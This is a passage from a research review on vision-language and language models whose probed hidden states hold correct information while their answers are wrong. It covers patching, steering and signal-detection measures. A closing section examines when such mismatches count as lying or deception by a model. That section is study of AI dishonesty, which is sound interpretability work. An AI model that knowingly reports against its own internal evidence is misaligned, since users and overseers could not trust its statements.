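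They trained probes on a separate set of photographs to read a count from the last position of the prompt, and used only intermediate layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new photographs. In 49.8% of the errors where the 3B model gave the familiar number, a probe at one or more of these layers gave the right number a probability above 50%. For the 7B model, the figure was 62.5%. Since a single layer was enough, it would help to know how often the probes gave a probability above 50% to a number that was neither the right answer nor the familiar one.

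The swap used the run on the edited image as the donor and the run on the ordinary image as the recipient. In the 3B model, Zhou and colleagues replaced only the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time (layers are numbered 0 to 35). They measured how much the score for the edited number rose relative to the score for the familiar one.

| Layer at which the last position was replaced | Average shift towards the edited number (logits) | Share of the full effect |
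|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.067 | 22% |
| 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| 35 (last) | 0.301 | 100% |

Replacing the state at the last layer is the same as replacing the output, so 0.301 is the edit's entire effect on the model's scores, and we calculated the last column from it. Swaps before about layer 21 had little effect. The jump at layer 27 came from the attention step, which copies information from earlier positions. The other half of the layer added nothing.

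So the last position seems to receive most of the relevant information at layer 27. But the full effect is small. A shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of "three" over "two" by only about 1.35, which is rarely enough to change the answer.

The middle layers of this model may well contain evidence that is decodable but unused. The probe often recovered the right count at the same position where inserting the state from the edited image barely affected the output. But the later layers may instead have collected evidence for two legs from the ordinary image, which was still in place, and overwritten the inserted state.

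Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on edited images and moved the trained decoder layers into the original model. As they replaced more layers, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Replacing only the middle layers raised it to 24.3%. Since only the decoder changed, the improvement suggests that the vision encoder was already supplying the necessary information. However, the training images came from the same dataset as the test, so the decoder may have memorised some of the answers.

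### Wrong answers to yes/no questions

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much more negative result. Zhang collected 200 errors on POPE's adversarial split from each of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Zhang then applied the logit lens to the last position in a range of mostly middle layers. The right answer ranked first in at least one of these layers in 74.5%, 91.0% and 68.5% of the errors, respectively.

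Zhang then tested whether this "encoded answer" affects the output. In the receiving run, the model had answered incorrectly; in the donor run, it had answered a different question correctly. Zhang replaced one position (the first token, the last image token or the last text token) at one layer at a time. This corrected the answer in 0 of 50 cases for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen, and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer isn't causally active.

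We don't think the experiment can show this, because of how Zhang chose the donors. Suppose there is a chair in the picture and the model wrongly answers "no". The right answer is "yes", so Zhang required a donor question whose right answer is "no" and which the model answered correctly. The model therefore answered "no" in both runs. Inserting the donor state should leave the wrong answer in place, and should do so more reliably the more the state controls the answer. The rate would be close to zero whether or not the model uses these states.

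Zhang excluded donors whose correct answer matched that of the receiving question because they could transfer the answer "yes" directly. That concern is reasonable, but a better solution would be to use the same photograph with and without the chair and compare the results with those from unrelated donors.

Zhang also swapped the outputs of single attention heads and found one exception, a head in layer 20 of InternVL3, where 26% of swaps corrected the answer. In a second sample the rate was 32%, but replacing the head's output with random numbers of the same size corrected 14% of answers, and replacing it with zeros corrected 10%. Some of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the head, regardless of what the donor contained. For Qwen, the paper reports no corrections in 12,600 runs, but the layers, positions, heads and pairs it lists would give 100,800 combinations, so it is unclear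 how many were tested.

### What the choice of positions explains

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, replaced different positions at different depths in the same model and on the same images. Their models were shown a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour and other properties, and had to choose a set of items that met several conditions. Dai and colleagues then altered one card outside the correct set to make it look like a good choice, and kept the cases where the model answered correctly on the original grid but incorrectly on the altered one.

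The donor run processed the original grid, and the receiving run processed the altered one. Control donors came from unrelated grids. The table shows how much more often matching donors corrected errors than control donors did, in percentage points. The test used Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 99 four-card grids.

| Positions replaced | Layer 0 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 96 | 88 |
| Image positions only | 96 | 37 |
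| Text positions only | No benefit | 36 |

In the earliest layers, all the evidence is at the image positions. By layer 24, some has spread to the text positions, so replacing either group alone leaves too much of the altered grid in place.

At layer 27, even replacing the whole prompt corrected only 3% of the errors, compared with 2% for control donors. The answers list several items, so this replacement fixes only the first word. The positions that produce the rest of the answer must already have received information from the altered grid. Zhou and colleagues found count information arriving at the last position at about the same depth in the same model. Dai and colleagues did not report layers 25 and 26 separately, but it is encouraging that results from two quite different tasks agree.

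This pattern explains most of the disagreement about where patching works. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the last position before the colour information had reached it, so the patch had no effect. Zhou and colleagues patched the same position at every layer and saw an effect only after the information had arrived.

An answer can also be readable at the last position before the final answer is fixed there. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the state at that position in layers near the point where the logit lens begins to favour "blue", but the output barely changed.

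Evidence can also remain readable in a model's layers after it has stopped affecting the answer. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) swapped the activations at all image positions between pairs of simple scenes that differed in one feature, such as the colour of a marked shape. They tested four models, using only pairs that the model had answered correctly. In early and middle layers, swaps from matched donors shifted the scores towards the donor's answer more often than swaps from control donors did. This advantage was less consistent at the last layer they tested, although probes could still read some of the features in late layers. The model may have already copied the information elsewhere by then, with the original still readable, so a failed swap at a late layer doesn't mean that the model never used the evidence.

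The choice of positions explains less of Zhang's result. The search stopped at layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen, which may be too early for the last position to determine the answer, and a single image position out of hundreds carries little information. But in InternVL3 the search covered layers 6 to 26 of 28, and in the latest of these layers the last position should largely determine the answer. The choice of donors would have produced a null result even in those layers.

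### An encoded answer or a habit of saying yes

Zhang's other main claim is that the middle layers encode the right answer in most errors. The paper reports that the lens showed the right answer for 95–100% of wrong "no" answers but for fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" answers.

Suppose the middle layers favoured "yes" whatever the image showed. The lens would then appear to recover the correct answer from every wrong "no", because the correct answer in those cases is "yes", and from none of the wrong "yes" answers. The overall recovery rate would equal the share of errors in which the model said "no". We can compare this prediction with Zhang's counts.

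| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "no" answers among 200 errors | 148 | 158 | 84 |
| Rate predicted if the lens always favoured "yes" | 74% | 79% | 42% |
| Rate reported | 74.5% | 91.0% | 68.5% |
| Wrong "yes" answers where the lens showed "no" | about 2% | 43–57% | 14–50% |

The prediction almost exactly matches LLaVA's lens results, so they give no reason to think that the model's middle layers had detected the objects it reported not seeing.

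The other two models don't fit as well. We calculated the last row from the paper's counts, which differ between runs because Zhang used different ranges of layers. Both sets of counts contradict the paper's claim that the figure is below 5% for every model. The lens did sometimes favour "no" in Qwen and InternVL3, so a constant "yes" can't fully explain the results. But the test counts a hit if the right answer ranks first in any of a dozen or more layers. With only two plausible answers, a lens whose top answer switched between them would often score a hit by chance. Zhang could check this by counting how often the lens shows the *wrong* answer for questions that the model gets right.

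An attempt to correct LLaVA's errors supports the simpler explanation. Zhang added the lens scores from layer 12 to the model's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers where the lens had shown "yes", but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. It also corrected 6 of 7 wrong "no" answers where the lens had not shown "yes". If the method worked by recovering an encoded answer, it should have failed on those seven. A constant push towards "yes", similar to the constant that Bendre and colleagues added to LLaVA's scores, would produce all of these results.

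Zhang accepts that the method doesn't raise overall accuracy, as we would expect if it mainly shifts the criterion. For Qwen and InternVL3, Zhang instead added an instruction to say "yes" when in doubt. This corrected about a fifth of wrong "no" answers and almost no wrong "yes" answers, which again looks like a shift in the criterion.

### Steering the count

Researchers can also test whether a probe has found something the model uses by pushing the hidden state in the direction that the probe reads. El-Shangiti and colleagues did this with InternVL2-1B, the smallest model in their counting study. Their probe has a list of weights for each count from one to nine, which we can write as w₁ to w₉. If the model said "four" and the right answer was "six", they changed the hidden state h at the last position of the prompt to

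h + α × s × (w₆ − w₄) / ‖w₆ − w₄‖

where s is the typical size of the numbers in h, α sets the strength of the push, and the division gives the direction a length of 1. There is no donor run, and the change applies at the layer where the probe works best.

With images of objects that varied in both colour and shape, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best push strength. On two other sets, it rose by about 6 to 8 points. Pushing in random directions didn't help, and very strong pushes reduced accuracy even in the probe's direction.

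This is good evidence that the probe's direction influences the number the model gives, but it doesn't show that the model had the right count. The researchers used the right answer to choose the direction, so a model with no information about the image could improve in the same way. Even with this help, the net gain was only about a quarter of the original errors on the best set. Pushing towards a wrong count would be a better control than using random directions. If that worked just as well, the direction would be a general way to change the number, with no special link to what the image shows.

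El-Shangiti and colleagues also had the model try again whenever a probe predicted an error, telling it that its previous answer was "definitely wrong". InternVL2-4B gained the most, rising from 34.6% to 50.2%. This feedback rules out one answer without supplying the right one. A model that then guessed at random among the other eight numbers would gain up to 8 points, and one that tried a neighbouring number would probably gain more. Telling the model after every answer that it was wrong worked about as well (50.9%), so the probe added little accuracy in this case.

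### Evidence that moves the score without changing the answer

Evidence can affect an answer to varying degrees. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, a different Zhou (2026) pasted the same worker near an excavator and far from it in 355 construction scenes, then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether the worker was in danger of being hit. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B called all of them hazardous.

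Distance did affect the models' scores. The nearer worker got the higher hazard score in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. Zhou splits the score into two parts:

score = b + Δ × r

Here r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, the offset b is the average score when the worker is far away, and Δ is the average change when the worker moves close. The model outputs "hazard" when the score is above zero. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03. The visual evidence shifts the score in the right direction, but b acts like a very lenient criterion and is so large that the models still usually output "hazard" for far scenes.

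Removing the worker from the same scenes cut Qwen's hazard rate to 11%, so its offset comes mostly from having both a worker and an excavator in view. InternVL still labeled every one of these scenes hazardous.

Zhou switched off attention heads in Qwen to find which parts of the model cause the offset. The eight heads whose attention to the image differed most between near and far scenes accounted for about 11% of the effect of distance, but removing them left the offset in place. Swapping their outputs between near and far scenes had no more effect than swapping those of control heads. The offset may come from many components, or from ones that Zhou didn't target.

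Probes distinguished near workers from far ones in new edited scenes, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. But on 140 unedited photographs, Qwen's probe was no better than chance (0.52). The probe may have learned something specific to a single pasted worker, so the claim that Qwen encodes a worker's distance in real scenes needs more support.

### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

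Some answers require a model to combine several pieces of evidence. In Dai and colleagues' card task, Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when shown one card at a time. When it had to choose three items from a grid of eight, only 19.75% of its choices met all the conditions.

Reading a crowded grid is harder than reading single cards, so Dai and colleagues also asked smaller models about each card while showing the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got every fact right for 362 of 400 grids, but chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those grids. Each grid has 56 possible three-card combinations and one is valid, so random choice would succeed 1.8% of the time.

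When the image comes first in the prompt, the image positions hold the same information for both kinds of question, so the facts the model could report one by one were also available when it made its choice. Locating the right cards wasn't the main difficulty either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97.5% of the sets right when the prompt described the three correct cards and asked for their labels, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out which cards to choose.

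Much of the difficulty has nothing to do with vision. Given the same facts as text, Gemma-3-27B still found a valid set only 33.5% of the time. With fewer conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 95% of the time when only the colours and types of the items mattered, 50% when only the budgets did, and 30% when the items only had to be compatible with each other. With all the conditions, it succeeded 13% of the time. Part of this drop is inevitable, since more conditions leave fewer valid sets.

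Dai and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a given item belonged to the correct set. With eight items, the average AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 across four models. A probe could do fairly well by detecting properties that make an item more likely to belong to the set, such as a low price and the required colour, so this result doesn't mean that the models had solved the puzzle internally.

We would not call these errors misreports, because the model may never have computed the right answer, even though its hidden states contain facts that together determine it. The more steps between the evidence and the answer, the less a wrong answer resembles a false description of something the model detected.

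The scenes used by Xu and colleagues need less calculation. The four models they tested averaged 87% to 91% on separate questions about colour, number, position and partly hidden shapes. When asked which side of a scene had more red circles, with the shapes partly hidden, the same models averaged 58.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to combine judgements, but errors about individual shapes could account for part of it. The combined scenes contained 16 to 24 shapes, and the models identified a single hidden shape only 73% to 81% of the time.

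Some models also barely responded to the image. The scenes came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and Gemma-4-E4B got both right in only 7% of pairs, although it was right about 52% of the individual images. By our calculation, it gave the same answer to both images in about 90% of pairs.

Written reasoning helped a great deal, raising Qwen3.5-9B from 66.5% to 94.0% on the same images and Gemma-4-E4B from 52.0% to 73.5%. Some of the corrections will have been lucky guesses. But reasoning can't restore details missing from the hidden states, so in most of Qwen3.5-9B's original errors, those states must have contained enough information for the right answer, which the model couldn't extract in a single step. The exception was Gemma-4-12B, which fell from 57.5% to 54.5%. It reached the length limit before answering in 42% of its attempts, though Xu and colleagues couldn't establish whether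 this caused the decline.

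## Scoring hidden states and answers on one scale

Researchers usually compare a probe with a model's answers by accuracy. In the document study by Kawasaki and colleagues, accuracy on colours and shapes was 92.8% for the probe and 68.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers. We calculate that d′ was about 2.9 for the probe and 0.9 for the answers, assuming that neither was biased and that half the correct answers were "yes". But a model with the probe's sensitivity would also get 68% right if its criterion were about 1.8 above or below zero. The accuracies therefore don't show whether the model loses most of the information before it answers or only needs a different criterion.

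To find out which, researchers can measure d′ for the probe, and both d′ and c for the answers, on the same trials. Each d′ needs a graded score for every image. The probe already produces one, and the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" serves as one for the answers. Because the area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the expected accuracy in a forced choice, reversing the forced-choice formula gives

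d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

This d′ doesn't depend on where either threshold lies. The criterion c comes from the yes/no answers in the usual way.

### Neurons and monkeys

Neuroscientists have made this kind of comparison for decades. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) trained three monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. Only some of the dots moved together while the rest appeared at random, so the experimenters could weaken the motion by having fewer dots move together. During the task, they recorded from 216 single neurons in MT, a region of visual cortex where most neurons respond to motion in a particular direction.

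The monkey's accuracy at each motion strength gives one curve, and the neuron's responses give another. *Processing of motion boundary orientation in macaque V2* describes a common way to calculate the neuron's curve, which is to compare its firing rates for the two stimuli at each strength and take the area under the ROC curve. In Britten and colleagues' experiment, most neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey. Earlier studies had mostly found neurons to be less sensitive than animals, but many of them compared data collected at different times, under different conditions or even from different species.

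The result also depends on the task and on how many neurons researchers record. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, which used a different motion task, the average MT neuron's threshold was 12 to 16 times as high as the monkey's. By contrast, in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons in mice and could decode orientation differences of about 0.35 degrees, almost 100 times smaller than the thresholds reported for mouse behaviour. They conclude that the mice's discrimination is limited by how later brain areas decode the visual signal.

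A probe on a VLM is much like that decoder, because it combines thousands of numbers and learns their weights from labelled examples. A high d′ for the probe therefore doesn't mean the model's later layers could easily use the same information.

Two observers can also be equally sensitive but make different mistakes. Neuroscientists check for this with *choice probability*, which measures how well a neuron's response predicts the animal's choice when stimulus strength stays the same. For a VLM, researchers could use only photographs that show a chair and check whether the model says "yes" more often when the probe's score is high.

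### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks a VLM "Is there steam over the cup?" about 200 photographs, half of which show steam. The researcher sorts both the probe's scores and the gaps between the model's yes and no logits into four levels. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Strong no | Weak no | Weak yes | Strong yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, steam | 5 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Probe, no steam | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
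| Answers, steam | 40 | 31 | 18 | 11 |
| Answers, no steam | 60 | 25 | 11 | 4 |

To find the probe's AUC, we pair every photograph that shows steam with every one that doesn't, which makes 10,000 pairs. The photograph with steam has the higher score in 8,425 pairs and ties in 1,100. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 0.90 and a d′ of about 1.8. The same calculation for the answers gives an AUC of 0.62 and a d′ of about 0.4.

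The model says "yes" to 29% of the photographs with steam and 15% of those without, so

c = −½[z(0.29) + z(0.15)] = −½(−0.55 − 1.04) = +0.80

These two rates give the answers a d′ of 0.48, slightly higher than the d′ computed from the AUC, because sorting the scores into only four levels creates many ties.

The model has a strict criterion, but making it answer "yes" more readily would remove few of its 86 errors. With a d′ of 0.48, moving c to zero would still leave about 81. The probe makes only 30 errors on the same photographs, so most of the model's errors come from answers that don't reflect information the probe can read.

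The researcher can also look at individual photographs. Suppose the probe detects steam in 85 of the 100 photographs that show it, and the model answers "yes" for 27 of those 85 and for 2 of the other 15. The model's answers for the other 58 of the 85 are likely misreports, though a few may reflect errors by the probe.

Other combinations of results would suggest other explanations:

| Probe d′ | Answer d′ | c | Likely explanation |
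|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Any | The information is missing, or the probe can't read it |
| High | Low | Any | The readout loses or ignores the information |
| High | High | Extreme | The information affects the answer, but the model is too reluctant or too ready to say "yes" |
| High | Below zero | Any | The answer follows something that points the wrong way |

If the answers have a clearly higher d′ than the probe, the probe is inadequate, because the model computes its answers from the hidden states.

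### Sensitivity below zero

A biased criterion can't explain the last row of the table. If the model said "yes" to 15% of the photographs with steam and 29% of those without, c would still be +0.80, but d′ would be −0.48. A change of criterion raises or lowers both rates together, so it can't reverse their order. d′ can be negative only if the photographs without steam produce more evidence of steam than those with it.

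This argument assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of photograph. Suppose it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without steam, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 with steam. An observer with a lenient threshold of −2 says "yes" to 95% of the photographs with steam and 98% of those without, so the usual formula gives a d′ of −0.33. The AUC is 0.61 wherever the threshold lies, so a d′ based on the AUC stays positive.

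### Human or AI text

The most complete use of this combined measurement is a study of text, with no images. In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Jochen Laubrock asked six open-weight language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a human or an AI wrote each German text. He tested each model before and after *post-training*, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

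The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock measured how much more probable the answer "AI" was than "human", and averaged this over both orders of the options. The probes used the hidden state at the last position, two thirds of the way through the layers.

| Texts | Median probe d′ | Answer d′ before post-training | Answer d′ after post-training |
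|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

The probes separated human from AI writing well, but the models' answers didn't, and the answer probabilities often ranked the texts in the wrong order, which gives a negative d′. A model could answer "human" every time and still have a negative d′ if it gave "AI" a slightly higher probability for human texts than for AI texts. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a negative d′ here doesn't mean that a model usually gave the wrong answer.

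A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the median probe. The hidden states contained useful information about vocabulary and style, but the probes' success doesn't show that the models had identified who wrote the texts.

A negative d′ also doesn't show that a model recognised AI writing and reported the opposite. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the two Gemma models. The same feature can indicate AI writing in a newspaper and human writing in a chat. After post-training, most of the models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but the AI-written chat messages were less formal than the human ones. A model that applied this rule to every text would rank the chat messages backwards without having identified who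 wrote them.

### How post-training changes the readout

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six models (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The answers became less sensitive in 14 of 18 comparisons between versions of the same model on the same texts. When two other versions of the prompt were included, the average drop was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The average effect is therefore fairly well established, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect for a particular model and kind of text.

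In another test, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. Probes reached or nearly reached the test's maximum measurable d′ of 4.54 in every model, before and after post-training. Post-training raised the d′ of Apertus's answers from −0.88 to 4.54 and that of OLMo 2's answers from 0.80 to 3.10. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already had perfect scores, and post-training slightly lowered OLMo 3's.

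Another probe may explain why the Apertus base model got these negated statements backwards. Laubrock trained the probe on simple affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and then applied it to the negated ones, where its d′ was −1.43. The probe seems to have learned whether the city and country match, ignoring the word "not". If the model's answers relied on the same signal, they would be wrong in the same way, but Laubrock didn't compare the two statement by statement.

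Swapping hidden states between versions of a model showed that, by the middle layers, the change from post-training was mostly at the positions after the text or statement. But in OLMo 2, much of the improvement on negated statements first appeared at the positions of the statement. In some models, post-training also made authorship harder to detect with probes at the last position. Post-training therefore changed more than the final step from evidence to answer.

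The different effects may come from the training data. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI. The d′ of its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, d′ was between −0.21 and 0.03 on all three.

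The model had apparently learned to use the features that distinguish AI from human news and applied them to chats, where they mislead. A news probe trained on the base model predicted the model's answers to individual chat messages with a rank correlation of 0.68. The correlation was similar among human messages alone (0.70) and AI messages alone (0.63), so it wasn't only due to the probe and the answers both separating human from AI messages.

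This is good evidence that a small amount of training can determine how a model uses information it already has. It doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made OLMo 2 worse at judging authorship, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline.

### Can the criterion move on its own?

Separating d′ from c is most useful if one can change without the other. Laubrock's prompts that put the share of AI texts at 20% or 80% test this, because they should change only the criterion, c. In the 14 comparisons where the models gave a reasonable mix of answers, c changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. Over all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so the separation holds approximately.

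The size of the shift is also informative. The odds that a text is from an AI are 1 to 4 at a share of 20% and 4 to 1 at a share of 80%. An ideal observer would therefore raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln 4 − ln(1/4) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and by nearly the same amount for every text. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their log-odds had become more extreme in general. The shift also varied widely between texts, so it was no longer a pure change of criterion. An uneven shift can change the order of the texts and therefore d′.

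### Steering a model that judges building damage

*FearCaut-Qwen* (October 2026), by Xiaoshan Zhou, tries to shift a VLM's criterion. Zhou gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of which were unsafe. Zhou calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states for frightening and neutral scenes, none of which showed damaged buildings. Zhou then added half of that difference to the model's hidden states during the building task. We calculated the counts below from the paper's rates.

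| | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The fear direction made the model far more likely to call a building unsafe. Zhou concludes that it moved the criterion without improving sensitivity, and the counts support this, but they don't show that sensitivity fell. The unsteered model flagged no safe buildings, so its d′ depends on the log-linear correction. A single false alarm would have lowered that d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, the same as with steering.

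The last row shows the same problem. Zhou lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's scores until that model flagged 38 buildings, as many as the steered model. If the assumptions of signal detection theory held exactly and the sample were large, d′ would have stayed at 1.52, but it fell to 0.53. Zhou argues that steering preserves sensitivity better than lowering the threshold does. But the steered model flagged only three more unsafe buildings and three fewer of the others, which is weak evidence for a difference.

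It is also unclear whether steering changed the model's decision rule or its description of the buildings. The model first described the damage in words, then graded the building from that description. Steering only the description produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings flagged, and steering only the grading produced 6%. A change in c doesn't have to come from the final decision, as Michel and Lau argue about human vision.

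### Measuring sensitivity as a slope

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use graded evidence to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Their test, FlipAct, also uses only text. It asks language models whether using a certain tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule calculates how much the tool would help:

ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

Here v is how far the room's humidity is from normal, and t is how far the tool would move it. A very dry room has v = −2 and the humidifier has t = +2, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is "yes". In a dangerously wet room (v = +3), the same humidifier gives a ΔU of −2, so the right answer is "no".

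Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to how often each model says "yes":

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, measures the criterion. Because every model is scored on the same evidence scale, crossing points are easier to compare than values of c from different benchmarks. However, τ correlates closely with c/d′ (r = 0.999), so if two models have the same c, the less sensitive one can have a more extreme crossing point.

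The curve also describes the models' behavior poorly. They responded to whether a tool would help or harm, but hardly to how much it would help or harm. In 9 of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ came from the fitted curve alone.

Eighteen of those 21 models answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. To help find out why, Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that requires strong evidence before recommending a tool should answer "yes" more often to the reversed question, while a model biased toward the word "no" should still answer "no". That bias explained most of the apparent caution in 4 of the 16 models. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers accounted for it.

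Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In Qwen3-8B, the criterion τ went from +2.33 to −2.11, while sensitivity a rose only from 0.47 to 0.55. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four models, though the results for two were too uncertain to rule out a modest change. Training Qwen3-8B on the right answers instead raised a to 1.09 and moved τ close to zero. So a model's criterion can move with little change in sensitivity, but training that improves sensitivity may also move the criterion.

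FlipAct measures the evidence in the question and how the model responds to it, much as Britten and colleagues varied motion strength and recorded the monkey's choices. They also recorded the monkey's neurons, but FlipAct has no equivalent measure of how well the model's hidden states represent the same evidence.

### The visual experiment still needed

We know of no visual study that has run the complete design, though one may exist. The building-damage study measured d′ and c for a VLM's answers, but its probes detected emotions in other scenes, not damage. Most visual studies with suitable probes report accuracy or AUC and leave out the criterion.

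A complete experiment could start with 1,000 photographs of cups without steam. Researchers would add steam to copies of each photograph at six strengths, from barely visible to obvious, and use the originals as steam-absent trials. With 1,000 photographs per strength, a d′ of 2 would have a standard error of about 0.07, if we treat the answers as independent.

The model would say whether each photograph shows steam, answering yes or no, and would also choose which of two photographs shows steam, with each pair presented in both orders. Also asking "Is the cup free of steam?" would reveal any preference for answering "yes" or "no". The model would rate its confidence in each answer, and researchers would calculate meta-d′ separately at each strength to keep the difficulty constant.

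Researchers would train probes on other photographs, choose the layers on a separate set, and measure the probes' d′ at the image positions and at the last position. They would plot these values and the d′ for both kinds of answer against the strength of the steam, to show how much sensitivity the model loses at each stage. If the probe at the image positions detects faint steam but the one at the last position doesn't, the information is probably lost between them. If both probes detect it but the answers don't, the loss comes later.

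Activation patching would test whether the answers depend on this information. Researchers would copy hidden states from a photograph with steam into the run on the same photograph without it, using states from unrelated photographs as a control. They would start with obvious steam because it should have a clear effect on the answer. This would show at which layers the information reaches the last position. They could then repeat the swap with fainter steam to see whether the information takes the same route and how faint the steam must be before it stops affecting the answer.

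## What misreporting means for honesty

Someone who calls a blue banana yellow may be mistaken or lying, and most people would respond differently in each case. When a VLM gives the wrong colour, it is harder to tell whether it is mistaken or lying, because a lie requires beliefs and intentions, and researchers disagree about whether language models have either.

### Truth, honesty and lying

A statement is *truthful* if it matches the world, whereas *honesty* depends on whether it matches what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines *lying* as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. *Deception* is broader. On the standard philosophical view, summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), it means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. A person can do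 this without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a crucial fact.

Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a true statement can still be a lie. Suppose a model mistakes a blue banana for a green one and, intending to mislead the user, says it is blue. The answer is correct, but it contradicts what the model believes.

| | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failure: no evidence for blue, says "yellow" | Wrong | A mistake |
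| Misreport: evidence for blue, says "yellow" | Wrong | Dishonest only if the evidence amounts to a belief |
| Lucky answer: no colour evidence, says "yellow" of a yellow banana | Right | No contradiction, but adding "I can see that it's yellow" would be false |

Both kinds of error hurt calibration if the model states high confidence, but a model that is sincerely overconfident can still be honest.

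A misreport is a mismatch between what a model represents and what it says. Every lie involves such a mismatch, but one can also arise without any intention to mislead. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a likely example. The models' answers about a visual illusion showed the same bias as people's, although the models contained accurate information about the stimulus. Neither warnings nor requests to suppress the bias removed it. Similarly, people still see an illusion after they learn that it is one, and they aren't lying when they describe how it looks.

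### When internal evidence counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether something in a language model's hidden states is enough like a belief to count as one. They look for an internal label that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A representation can meet the criteria to varying degrees, and they accept that perhaps no language model has one that qualifies. Their criteria concern text, but we can apply them to the sentence "This banana is blue".

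*Accuracy* requires the representation to be right about things the model ought to know. Colour probes often pass this test, but a probe can pass by tracking another property that coincides with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to detect true sentences with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe for blue bananas could fail similarly if it relied on bluish lighting.

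*Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent. If it marks "This banana is blue" as true, it should mark "This banana is yellow" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change how it is marked. Veikherman and colleagues' colour probe could fail this test by finding evidence for both red and green in the same traffic light. A model can have evidence for both colours without being incoherent, as long as it doesn't believe both.

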